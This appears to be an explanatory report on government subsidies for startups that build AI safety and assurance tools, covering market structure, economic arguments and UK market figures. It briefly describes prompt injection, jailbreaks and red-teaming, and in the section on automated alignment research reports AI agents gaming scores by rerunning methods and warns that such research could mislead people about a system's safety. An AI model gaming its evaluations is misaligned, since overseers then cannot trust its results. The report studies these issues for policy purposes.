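# Government subsidies for startups that build AI safety tools: design options and the development of the market

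## What AI safety tools are, who makes them and who buys them

An AI safety tool is a product or service that helps find, measure, prevent or contain harm from an AI system. The harm can range from a customer-service chatbot leaking account details to a model giving a terrorist useful help with a weapon. Some tools are software that a company installs and runs itself. Others are closer to consulting, in which outside specialists attack a model or interview its developers, and then write a report.

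Startups make many AI safety tools, and governments have begun to subsidise these startups, partly because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the tools. The subsidies include grants, prizes, public contracts, equity investments and free computing power. How well each form suits a startup depends a good deal on what the startup sells and to whom.

### Safety tools and AI assurance

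British officials usually write about "AI assurance" rather than AI safety tools. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) borrows the word "assurance" from accountancy and defines the activity as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. A provider gathers data on how the system performs, compares the results with a benchmark such as a technical standard, and reports the findings to managers, customers or regulators. The methods listed in the guidance include bias audits, which check for unfair patterns in a system's input data and decisions, and conformity assessments, which show that a product meets set requirements before it goes on sale.

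Assurance and safety tools only partly overlap. A bias audit is both. A filter that blocks malicious messages is a safety tool because it prevents harm, but it provides no evidence about whether to trust the system behind it. Assurance also includes services that few people would call tools. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides the products on sale into technical tools that assess AI systems and a second group of consulting, training and procedural help. British figures for the "assurance market" therefore cover advisory contracts and training courses as well as software.

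Third-party assurance is done by a firm that neither built nor uses the system it checks. The obvious argument for it is that developers have a reason to be lenient when they check their own systems. In DSIT focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants said they would not trust checks that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a check might involve. Assessors interview everyone involved in the system, from managers to the people it affects, and score each stage of its development against a rubric of good practice. The customer receives a report with recommended improvements. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help.

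Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from auditing. They define an audit as an evaluation of a system's results, usually after release, to find breaches of rules. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and is meant to improve it. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, uses "audit" for a continuing review of a whole company's practices, close to what Kim and colleagues call assurance.

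### Five groups of products

*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, sorts the field into five groups. It uses the term "AI assurance technologies" for software, hardware and services for managing risks from AI. This category is wider than the government's published portfolio of assurance techniques because it includes products that do not exist yet.

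**Alignment techniques** aim to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intended. Most of the examples in the briefing are lines of research, such as using today's AI systems to help invent new alignment methods, rather than products for sale. Formal safety guarantees are closer to a product. Sequent, a London startup, has a tool that searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules, as Dina reported in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (2026). If the search succeeds, the customer receives a proof that covers every case within its stated assumptions, not just those a tester thought to try. However, the proof's value depends on how well the safety rule was written, and proving something about a program's code is much easier than proving what a large language model will do.

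**Security for AI systems** protects them from theft, tampering and misuse. A typical product is an AI firewall, software that sits between a model and its users and checks inputs and outputs. It can stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads, hoping the model will follow them. A firewall usually works without any change to the model. This group also includes hardware, such as tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips.

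**Auditing tools** look for faults and produce evidence about them. Promptfoo, an American startup, sells a platform that simulates attacks on a company's AI system. According to Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, these attacks include prompt injections, leaks of sensitive data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) says the platform helps large businesses find and fix security problems during development. Other auditing products are services. The British Standards Institution, for example, examines a customer's algorithms, models and datasets against technical standards and independently verifies that the system performs as intended.

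**Risk-management tools** help an organisation oversee an AI system day to day. Observability software continuously records a model's inputs, internal states and decisions, and displays them live so that engineers can spot unexpected behaviour. This group also includes incident-response software and templates for reports to regulators.

**Authentication tools** identify AI-generated content and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A company that buys a digital-signature tool can add identifying information to its files so that others can trace where the files came from. Similarly, agents can carry an ID that websites use to identify the software they are dealing with.

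These groups overlap. Promptfoo's product is an auditing tool in this scheme, but the trade press calls the company a security startup. A public fund for "AI security" and one for "AI assurance" may therefore attract much the same applicants.

### Who makes the tools

DSIT counted 524 firms that supply AI assurance in Britain. Only 84 were specialised companies, most of them very small. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, and 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The British startups that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways name include Mindgard, Advai, Holistic AI and Aligned AI.

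AI developers are major customers and also the largest group of suppliers. DSIT's explanation for their role as suppliers is that they can see how a model was made, while outsiders often cannot. This is awkward for a startup, because its best potential customer holds the information it needs to build a good product and could build a rival one.

Consultancies have the clients and staff for AI safety work but may be unwilling to take the risk. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect large firms such as Deloitte to avoid most early-stage work in the field because steadier business offers a safer return, whereas a startup can only grow by taking risks. A large firm can also enter the field by acquisition, as Deloitte did when it bought Gryphon Scientific, which had tested for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with OpenAI and Anthropic.

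Non-profits do much of the outside testing of the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists METR, which evaluates general-purpose models, and SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, among the specialist evaluators. Government bodies also test models, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the specialist non-profits and state institutes together probably employ a few hundred people. DSIT left non-profits out of its count because they do not sell commercial services. A subsidy open only to companies would also exclude them.

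### Who buys them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few but have large needs. One of their suppliers is Alice, which does red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Dina reported in *Schwartz* (2026) that Alice's customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

Far more firms deploy AI than build it. OpenAI said when it announced its purchase of Promptfoo that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used the startup's tools. In Britain, DSIT found that specialised assurance firms sold mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where outside checks are already routine. Most customers wanted to protect their reputation, which is a narrower aim than preventing all the harm their systems might do.

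Governments need checks on the AI they use in public services. Cooper, writing for BCS, the British professional body for computing, notes that public buyers can also encourage private buyers to require assurance by making it a condition of sale themselves.

Insurers mostly influence the sale of AI safety tools indirectly. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a June 2026 post by the British technology trade association, insurers now consider assurance practices when they decide on cover, and investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest. In both cases, the company seeking cover or investment still has to get the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility that insurers could pay auditors directly, since an insurer loses money if an auditor is too lenient. At the time of that paper, January 2026, philanthropy and the AI companies themselves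 provided most of the money for outside assessment of frontier models.

### How startups raise money, and where public money can enter

A startup usually spends more than it earns for its first few years. Investors cover the difference by buying shares, in a series of rounds. A seed round pays for a first version of the product and a small team. A Series A round normally comes once some customers are using the product, and pays for more engineers and a sales staff. Later rounds pay for expansion. Investors may get their money back when another company buys the startup or it lists its shares on a stock exchange.

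Promptfoo went through most of this quickly. According to Kovacs, it raised more than $23 million in total, including $18.4 million from a Series A round in July 2025 that reportedly valued the company at $86 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the Series A investors bought about 21% of the company. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price. For comparison, Sequent raised $2.2 million in early funding, while Alice, which is much further along, raised $140 million in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital.

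Established security companies have often bought startups that make these tools. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* gives a price of $650 million for Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI and $260 million for CrowdStrike's purchase of Pangea. Check Point bought Lakera to add AI protection to its own product range. A startup whose product is an alignment technique has fewer obvious buyers, which affects how much early investors will pay for its shares.

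The sale of a toolmaker can also change what its customers get. Once OpenAI owns Promptfoo, Promptfoo's tests of OpenAI models are no longer third-party assurance, regardless of their quality.

Public money can enter at any of these stages. Before the seed round, a research grant can fund work to find out whether an idea works. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed £10 million of seed grants for technologies that need more validation before anyone can build a prototype, along with free use of public computing power. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Once a prototype exists, a prize or a first public contract may do more good than another grant, because it gives private investors some evidence of demand. Later, a government can buy shares alongside private investors. Unlike most grants, this gives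 the public a stake in any eventual sale.

Push funding is money that a funder pays before or during the work, whatever the result. The usual example is a grant for engineers' salaries. If the project fails, the funder bears most of the loss.

Pull funding is money that a funder pays only when someone reaches a stated result, as with a prize or a promise to buy a product that meets a specification. Until then, the startup has to find the money for the work, and it bears the loss if it fails or a competitor reaches the result first.

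Matched funding is private money that a recipient must add to public money. For example, a startup with a grant for 70% of a £100,000 project must raise the other £30,000 itself. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggest a variant for prizes, in which an outside donor would add at least £500,000 to a £1 million prize.

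## Why the market may supply too few safety tools

Companies already buy AI safety tools, and some toolmakers have been acquired for hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that wants to subsidise these tools needs a reason to think the market will leave useful ones unbuilt. The usual reason in economics is that a tool can benefit many people who never pay for it, so its maker earns less than the tool is worth to society.

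### Public goods and spillovers

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it. Street lighting is a common example. A company that tried to sell it house by house would find few customers, because each household could wait for a neighbour to pay. Economists call this free-riding.

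Most AI safety tools are private products with spillovers, meaning benefits that go to people who did not pay. If a hospital buys a tool that catches a faulty diagnostic model, it avoids a lawsuit, but the tool also protects patients from a wrong diagnosis. These spillovers don't make the tools public goods. Software is non-rival, because many customers can run copies at once, but a seller can easily exclude people with a licence key. Audits are rival, because an auditor can't spend the same week at two banks.

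Published safety research is much closer to a pure public good than safety software is. Once a paper on making models less deceptive is online, any company can use the method, including competitors of the company that funded it. A startup may well publish a testing method and also sell software that makes the method convenient. It will earn most of its revenue from the software, although the paper will probably produce most of the benefits to others that it isn't paid for.

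Commercial research also spills over. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes how firms can free-ride on improvements that another firm has discovered. In one theory it describes, inventors combine each new idea with many older ones, so the return on research may rise as knowledge accumulates.

### The argument from Nelson and Arrow

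The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow worked out the standard case for public support of research around 1960. Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, dealt with research done without a particular product in mind. The main economic value of such research is that it makes later inventions possible. Nobody can predict which ones, and a firm that pays for the research will probably capture only a small part of the benefit.

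Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information and argued that competitive markets would produce too little of it. One reason is that research is risky, since nobody can perfectly predict its results from the money and effort that go in. An inventor can't buy insurance against failure, because a payout for failing would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects at once, but a startup with one product can't.

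Information is also hard to own. A buyer can copy it at almost no cost, anyone who uses it productively reveals part of it, and employees carry it to their next jobs. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. The firm that ran the tests might be able to charge companies that use the metal at high temperatures. But a researcher who then tries chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and the firm could not charge for that under any workable patent law. A startup faces a similar problem when it shows that a new attack works on one chatbot and other firms try variations of it on theirs.

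Arrow's remaining reason is that any number of people can use the same information without using it up. Once it exists, society benefits most if it is free, but then nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. If the owner charges for it, some people who would have benefited go without. Customers also have trouble deciding what to pay, since they can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. A customer for a safety test has much the same problem, because it has to agree to a fee before anyone knows whether the test will find a fault.

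Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research. He concluded that the government, or another body that does not need to make a profit, would have to pay for part of the work. He was much less sure how large that part should be, and hoped at most that governments could estimate the returns on past research and adjust their spending accordingly.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, later still agreed with most of his old paper, but objected to explaining universities and public programmes simply as responses to "market failure". Showing that markets do a job badly doesn't show that another institution does it well. An argument for subsidising safety tools therefore also has to show that officials can pick sensible projects, and that a startup is a better recipient than a university or a non-profit.

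Nelson also repeated his view that basic findings should stay open to everyone, because a patent holder can keep rivals from building on them. A startup has commercial reasons to patent its findings or keep them secret. A government that funds the work for its spillovers should probably require the startup to publish at least some of the results.

### Four barriers in AI assurance

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to study the British assurance market. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the resulting report, identifies four barriers to growth: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure.

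Buyers of assurance often can't tell a good tool from a bad one. This is a case of **information asymmetry**, where one side of a deal knows more than the other. DSIT found no system in Britain for checking whether assurance products work, and cited a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could cause harm. If buyers can't recognise quality, they won't pay extra for it, and a startup gains little by building a better product. Quality marks are one possible remedy.

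Sellers lack information as well. According to the UK government, companies under audit may withhold details of their systems to protect commercial secrets or because they fear that sharing too much would compromise their security. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, also lists poor access to systems and documents among the obstacles for outside assurers.

**Positive externalities** are also called spillovers. Buyers who mainly want to protect their reputations will pay to prevent harms that their customers would notice and blame them for. DSIT's focus groups suggest that the public worries about a fairly narrow range of risks, so companies can learn little from consumers' choices about how much the other risks matter.

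**Uncertainty** is mainly about future rules. A startup that builds a tool for a regulation that never arrives may lose its whole investment, and a customer that expects new rules may wait to read them before buying. Many companies find even the present rules confusing. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* also lists a lack of long-term funding among the problems suppliers face in that sector.

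**Coordination failure** occurs when no firm gains much by acting first, even though all would gain by acting together. The main example here is the lack of shared terms and standards. In the same DSIT survey, 31% of firms named the lack of standard international terminology as a barrier to understanding. A single startup could write a standard, but it would bear the cost alone, and the standard would be useless unless competitors adopted it. Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, based on conversations with leaders in health care, finance, property and AI assurance, reaches a similar conclusion about the wider arrangements that let companies trust AI products.

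The evidence that these barriers hold the market below its potential is fairly weak. DSIT puts the gap between the market's turnover and possible demand at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a very wide range. Frontier Economics relied partly on interviews with people involved in the market, some of whom would presumably gain from government help.

Paying toolmakers would not fix some of the four barriers, such as confusing terminology and uncertain law. Of the five policy areas Frontier Economics suggests, only support for research and development is clearly a subsidy for making tools. The others are awareness of AI risks, incentives for companies to use assurance, accreditation, and consortiums.

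### When a subsidy changes what a company does

A simple model shows when paying a toolmaker does help. Suppose that a startup is deciding whether to build a tool. Let p be the chance that the tool works and V the amount the startup would earn from it if it does. E is the spillover, the value of a working tool to everyone else. C is the cost of development, and s is a grant that the startup receives whether or not the tool works. The startup builds the tool if

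pV + s ≥ C

and society gains from the tool if

p(V + E) > C.

The grant does not appear in the condition for society, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the startup.

Suppose a tool has a 25% chance of working and, if it works, would earn the startup £6 million and bring other people £16 million in benefits. The expected benefit is then £1.5 million for the startup (pV) and £4 million for everyone else (pE). Development costs £2 million, so without a grant the startup would lose £0.5 million on average and doesn't build the tool. Society would have gained £3.5 million on average (£1.5 million plus £4 million minus £2 million). A grant of £0.5 million is just enough to change the startup's decision.

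Now suppose the tool would earn the startup £9.2 million, so pV is £2.3 million. The startup expects a profit of £0.3 million and builds the tool without help. A grant of £0.5 million raises its expected profit to £0.8 million and changes nothing else. Evaluators say such a grant has no additionality, because everything it paid for would have happened without it. If the startup accepts the grant and raises less from investors as a result, public money has crowded out private money.

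The spillover is £4 million in both cases, but a subsidy is justified only if the startup wouldn't go ahead without it. Officials can't easily find this out, because applicants know their prospects better than the government does and have a reason to exaggerate their need for the money. A fund that chooses the strongest business plans may also end up choosing the startups that would have gone ahead anyway.

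Raising £1 in tax also costs society more than £1, because taxes change people's behaviour (a tax on wages, for example, leads some people to work less). Suppose the extra cost is 30p for each £1 raised. A £0.5 million grant then costs society £0.15 million on top of the transfer. The gain in the first case falls from £3.5 million to £3.35 million, and in the second case the grant causes a net loss of £0.15 million.

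If officials can't tell these startups apart, they might give £0.5 million to every applicant. With these figures, such a fund would break even if only one grant in 23 changed a startup's decision. This apparently strong case for subsidies depends almost entirely on the £4 million spillover, the hardest number to measure. If pE were only £0.6 million, society would gain £0.1 million from the tool, less than the cost of raising the grant. If pE were below £0.5 million, the grant would lead the startup to build something worth less than it cost.

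The model also assumes that investors care only about the average result, whereas Arrow's point about risk suggests that many would turn down the £2.3 million project as well. It leaves out the possibility that a grant changes how quickly a startup builds a tool, or how good the tool is, without changing whether the startup builds it.

### Three tools compared

Most of the benefit of an **AI firewall** goes to the company that installs it, which avoids leaks of its own data and embarrassing answers from its own chatbot. People whose details would have leaked also benefit, but companies without a firewall can be harmed if attackers turn to them instead. AI firewalls already sell well, so a grant for an ordinary one would probably resemble the £2.3 million case.

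A **bias audit** is somewhere in the middle. An employer that has its hiring software audited gets some protection against discrimination claims and bad press, but much of the benefit goes to job applicants, who have no part in the sale. How much the employer will pay depends largely on the law, because the risk of expensive lawsuits over unfair rejections gives it a financial reason to care about applicants' interests. Even then, the employer may prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find anything wrong.

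An **interpretability tool** helps researchers understand what happens inside a model, rather than judge it only by its answers. If such a tool revealed that a powerful model was hiding its intentions, almost everyone would benefit. But the tool would have few possible customers, mainly frontier developers and research institutes, and its makers might well publish the method. This makes it close to a public good. The same technique could be a more ordinary private product if a bank used it to find out why its loan model was making mistakes.

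### What buyers and AI companies already pay for

An obvious objection to subsidies is that companies want AI that works and will pay for tools that make it reliable and secure. *Going pro?* (2025), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, describes market forces as a potentially strong incentive to improve assurance. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* quotes some of the institute's reasons: a company can protect its reputation, win customers' trust and show investors that it has reduced the risk of an expensive failure.

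Insurance can strengthen these incentives. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how companies adopt risk-reducing technology to get lower premiums, and how that technology can then become standard practice. An insurer may even have a reason to pay for protection that benefits people other than the buyer. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. The homeowner has little reason to consider the neighbours, but a company that insures most of the street does. However, this works only if insurers are willing to cover AI, and the CSIS article warns that they are pulling back.

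How well customer demand works depends on who would be hurt. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses the example of UL, an organisation that tests consumer products for safety. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests but still want them to be rigorous, because the buyers are usually the people a fault would injure. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who neither bought the system nor agreed to its use. The objection is therefore strong for a tool that stops a company's chatbot from giving wrong refunds, but much weaker for one that stops strangers from using a model to build a weapon.

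Another objection is that frontier developers can build their own tools. They have the money, the staff and full access to their models, and they can spread the risk across many projects, as Arrow described. If a developer is about to build a tool anyway, a grant for a startup to build the same thing is largely wasted.

But a developer's own spending may not match what society needs. DSIT warns that in-house teams may accept more or less risk than the people who use their systems would, and so spend the wrong amount on assurance. A developer also can't provide third-party assurance of its own models, and a tool it keeps in-house can't be used on other developers' models. Arrow argued that a monopolist has less incentive to invent than an outsider who can license the same idea to a competitive industry, because the monopolist's profits from the invention partly replace profits it was already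 making. This may apply in part to frontier AI, which is not a monopoly but has only a few large companies.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research. It also helped turn language models into popular commercial products. If faster progress leaves less time to address AI's dangers, such work has a harmful spillover as well as a good one.

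In the model, E then becomes the benefits to other people minus the harm from faster progress. In the £1.5 million case, the tool would still be worth building if the expected harm was less than £3.5 million. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this harm, and people disagree about whether faster progress is harmful at all. CSIS counts faster adoption of AI among the benefits of risk-reducing technology, and the UK government supports assurance partly because it expects assurance to make companies more willing to adopt AI. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would count the same effect as a harm.

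The objection that subsidies could speed up AI applies little to bias audits and much more to new methods of training the most capable models. Developers have a commercial reason to pay for training methods that make a model more useful. A funder worried about speeding up AI could therefore leave those methods to the market and pay for tests and monitoring instead, without giving up much work that depends on subsidies.

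### Pricing the harm instead

A government could also make companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause, through a tax or through liability (the legal duty to compensate people for damage), and leave the choice of tools to the market. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) discusses a similar choice in environmental policy. A factory that can pollute for free has little reason to buy cleaner equipment, so its inventors have too few customers. They also lose part of their reward to imitators. A pollution tax creates customers but does not stop imitation, and a research grant helps cover the cost of invention without giving the factory a reason to buy.

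Jaffe and colleagues concluded that governments need a mix of policies. An article in the environmental magazine Grist cites several studies in which combining a carbon price with research support achieved the same result at a lower cost than either policy alone.

Making customers liable for harm from their use of AI could increase demand for safety tools, much as a pollution tax increases demand for cleaner equipment. The startup in the earlier example expects to earn £1.5 million from a tool that costs £2 million. Suppose that £3 million of the £4 million spillover is harm that other people avoid, and £1 million is knowledge that other developers pick up. If customers were liable for the harm, they would pay up to £3 million more for the tool, on average. The startup would need only £0.5 million of that to go ahead, and officials would not have to guess which startups deserved a grant.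 Unlike a subsidy for tools, liability would also give customers a reason to consider other ways to reduce the harm, such as not using AI for the riskiest tasks.

However, liability only works if a court can trace the damage to a particular system and the company responsible can afford to pay. A company has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond what its assets could cover. A tax is hard to set because AI risk has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon. Even perfect liability would not reward the startup for the £1 million of knowledge. Pricing the harm therefore looks better than a subsidy when the damage is fairly common and has an identifiable victim, as with the harms that firewalls and bias audits address. It is less promising for research into rare and very large disasters.

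Other measures can also make buyers care about harm. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) considers insurance, certification, procurement standards and investor due diligence, all of which depend on AI companies disclosing standard information. Economists don't know in advance which combination will work best. In the 2005 journal version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues recommended that governments try different policies and evaluate the results systematically.

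### What happens when research gets cheaper

All of this takes the cost of development as given, but AI is starting to do some of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

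For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one, combined across three to five tests. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

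The agents found methods that improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, a full run with five agents would cost around $960 in model fees, not counting the chips, and eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

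Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against an average of 20% for six human researchers. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison was also uneven, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result for each fault was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The chosen methods also seem to have made the small models somewhat worse at following instructions, although each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues conclude only that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed human researchers, on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

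If results like these carry over to commercial products, C will fall. Suppose that research makes up half of the £2 million in the earlier example and that agents cut its cost by 60%. C would then be £1.4 million, and the startup that expected to earn £1.5 million would go ahead without a grant. A useful subsidy could therefore become a waste of money within a year. Other tools that were too expensive even with a grant would become worth subsidising.

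But V may also fall. A customer that can fix sycophancy with its own agents for about $1,000 has little reason to pay a startup to do it, and Anthropic has made the software that runs its agents available for free. Frontier developers are especially well placed to do the work themselves. Chen and colleagues also had a weaker Claude model train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training.

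Checking the agents' work may become the larger expense. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects in which each run produced a couple of hundred sets of jargon-filled code changes, which often misled the researchers who read them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that, on problems where success is hard to judge, automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents were not trying to mislead anyone.

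The agents also need tests that measure the fault they are trying to fix. Chen and colleagues could study these ten faults only because other researchers had already built public tests for them, and they found that fixes developed with a single test did not hold up elsewhere. Rare or newly discovered faults often have no tests. A good public test helps every developer whose agents use it, but its maker can't easily charge them. As finding fixes gets cheaper, the stronger case for public money may be for building tests.

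## How the market for safety products has developed

The market for AI safety tools has grown quickly since 2023, but researchers disagree about which products belong in it, so estimates of its size vary widely. Some of the most detailed figures come from the UK, because its government has paid for several studies of firms that sell AI assurance and AI security.

### The British market in 2024

DSIT valued the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024. This is gross value added, the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up, so total sales were higher. The 524 suppliers employed an estimated 12,572 people.

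The 84 firms that offer assurance as a core product contributed £0.36 billion, only about a third of the value. The other £0.65 billion came from AI developers, diversified firms such as consultancies, and companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. The £0.36 billion figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating how much independent toolmakers contribute.

Including the consultancies changes the number of firms far more than the number of jobs. The 182 diversified firms make up over a third of the 524, but specialised firms and AI developers employ 96% of the workforce. That leaves about 500 people at the diversified firms and the 33 in-house adopters, an average of between two and three each. Including AI developers matters much more, and it means that the total isn't a measure of third-party assurance.

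The UK government's 2025 roadmap says that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. Its introduction gives a total of 161 suppliers, citing DSIT's 2024 research, while its foreword gives over 524 without naming a source. The smaller figure covers "UK-based" firms, so the larger one probably includes foreign companies that operate in Britain.

The number of specialised firms seems to have grown fast. DSIT's survey found 84, almost five times the 17 that an official study found in 2023. Some of the increase may come from more thorough searching. When the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* found 20% more cyber security firms than the previous edition, it reported that better data had helped to find companies missed before. But DSIT saw signs of growth at 80% of the specialised assurance firms, so better counting probably does not explain the whole increase.

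The total looks high compared with the AI industry as a whole. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, all British AI companies produced £11.8 billion in GVA and employed 86,139 people that year. Assurance would be equivalent to about 9% of that output and 15% of those jobs. These shares are large for a market the government calls "nascent", which suggests that DSIT's researchers defined assurance broadly.

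International comparisons are scarce. DSIT found that, relative to economic activity, the British market was larger than those of the United States, Germany and France. The American economy is several times the size of Britain's, so the American market could still be much larger in absolute terms.

### The gap between sales and possible demand

DSIT's estimated gap of £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion is the difference between possible demand and the market's turnover (total sales). Adding the gap to the £1.01 billion GVA figure would understate possible demand, because turnover is larger than GVA.

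Across the British AI sector, revenue in 2024 was about twice gross value added (GVA). If the same was true of assurance, turnover was roughly £2 billion and possible demand was between £3.1 billion and £7.1 billion. Sales would then have met about 29% to 65% of possible demand.

This extra demand is an estimate of what customers might buy, not of what they have ordered. People interviewed by Frontier Economics thought that supply lagged behind potential demand, which would be a reason to help toolmakers. But they also thought that demand itself was too low, and a grant for building another tool wouldn't do much to raise it.

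### Newer figures for AI security

In June 2026, techUK was still using the 2024 total for the assurance market. The government has published newer figures for one part of it, the security of AI systems. Its 2026 cyber security analysis found 111 firms in Britain that openly sold AI security, up from 66 a year earlier. Of these, 32 specialised in it. They had combined revenue of £69.4 million and the equivalent of 417 full-time staff, 51% more than in the previous study.

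The average specialist therefore had about £2.2 million in revenue and 13 employees. The 84 assurance specialists that DSIT identified contributed an average of £4.3 million each in GVA, which is normally well below revenue. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, since assurance covers more than security, but it is another reason to treat the 2024 figures as approximate.

The remaining 79 firms sell AI security alongside other services. The 111 firms employ more than 171,000 people, but the researchers couldn't tell how many work on securing AI. Of the firms, 47% had their headquarters in Britain and 40% were American. If the British government paid customers to buy AI security, some of the money would probably go to American suppliers.

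Over half of the 111 firms sold services to secure AI models, and 43% sold advice. Red-teaming and similar tests had become a distinct type of service, offered by 21% of the firms. One small company told the researchers that it had done a single AI testing job the year before and 14 or 15 since. In DSIT's 2024 survey, only 35% of business leaders were familiar with red-teaming, compared with 98% for risk assessments.

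Products for AI agents were much rarer. Only 5% of the firms sold tools that control which systems an agent can use, although the researchers expected that share to grow quickly as more companies adopt agents.

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) asked 50 AI security providers how interested their customers were. Average ratings ranged from 6.2 to 7.2 out of 10, depending on the type of work. Penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission, was among the most popular services at almost every stage of an AI system's life. Firms adapted this old security service to AI, and they could probably have done so without a research grant.

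DSIT also asked what would encourage providers to expand their services. The most common answer was more demand from clients, at 70%, and 51% chose legislation. The survey was small, and suppliers have an interest in laws that require people to buy their products. Even so, the answers suggest that many established firms are held back more by a lack of customers than by an inability to build products.

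Some potential customers do their own AI assurance. In a January 2026 study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Karner, Knack and colleagues drew on 15 interviews with people in government and industry who work on defence and security. British national security organisations had adopted AI early, when few outside firms sold assurance, so they built their own methods. They still do most of their assurance in-house and buy outside tools only for certain specialised tests.

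The armed forces depend more on suppliers because they are short of technical staff. Police forces have also bought outside tests of their live facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory checked its accuracy and bias, with help from a private subcontractor. A large public buyer doesn't always create a large market for startups. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has made one of its own tools, a system for keeping records about AI models, free for anyone to use.

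### How much growth the forecasts assume

Forecasts for this market are easier to judge as annual growth rates than as totals. Frontier Economics expects the British AI assurance market to grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion in 2035. That would require average growth of about 18% a year, with the market doubling roughly every four years.

This is a fairly cautious forecast. Frontier Economics assumed that growth would continue at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remained. But DSIT's summary presents the same figure as one the market could exceed "if opportunities to drive future growth are realised". The difference matters when evaluating a subsidy, because a government can't count growth to £6.53 billion as a result of its grants if the market would reach that size without further help.

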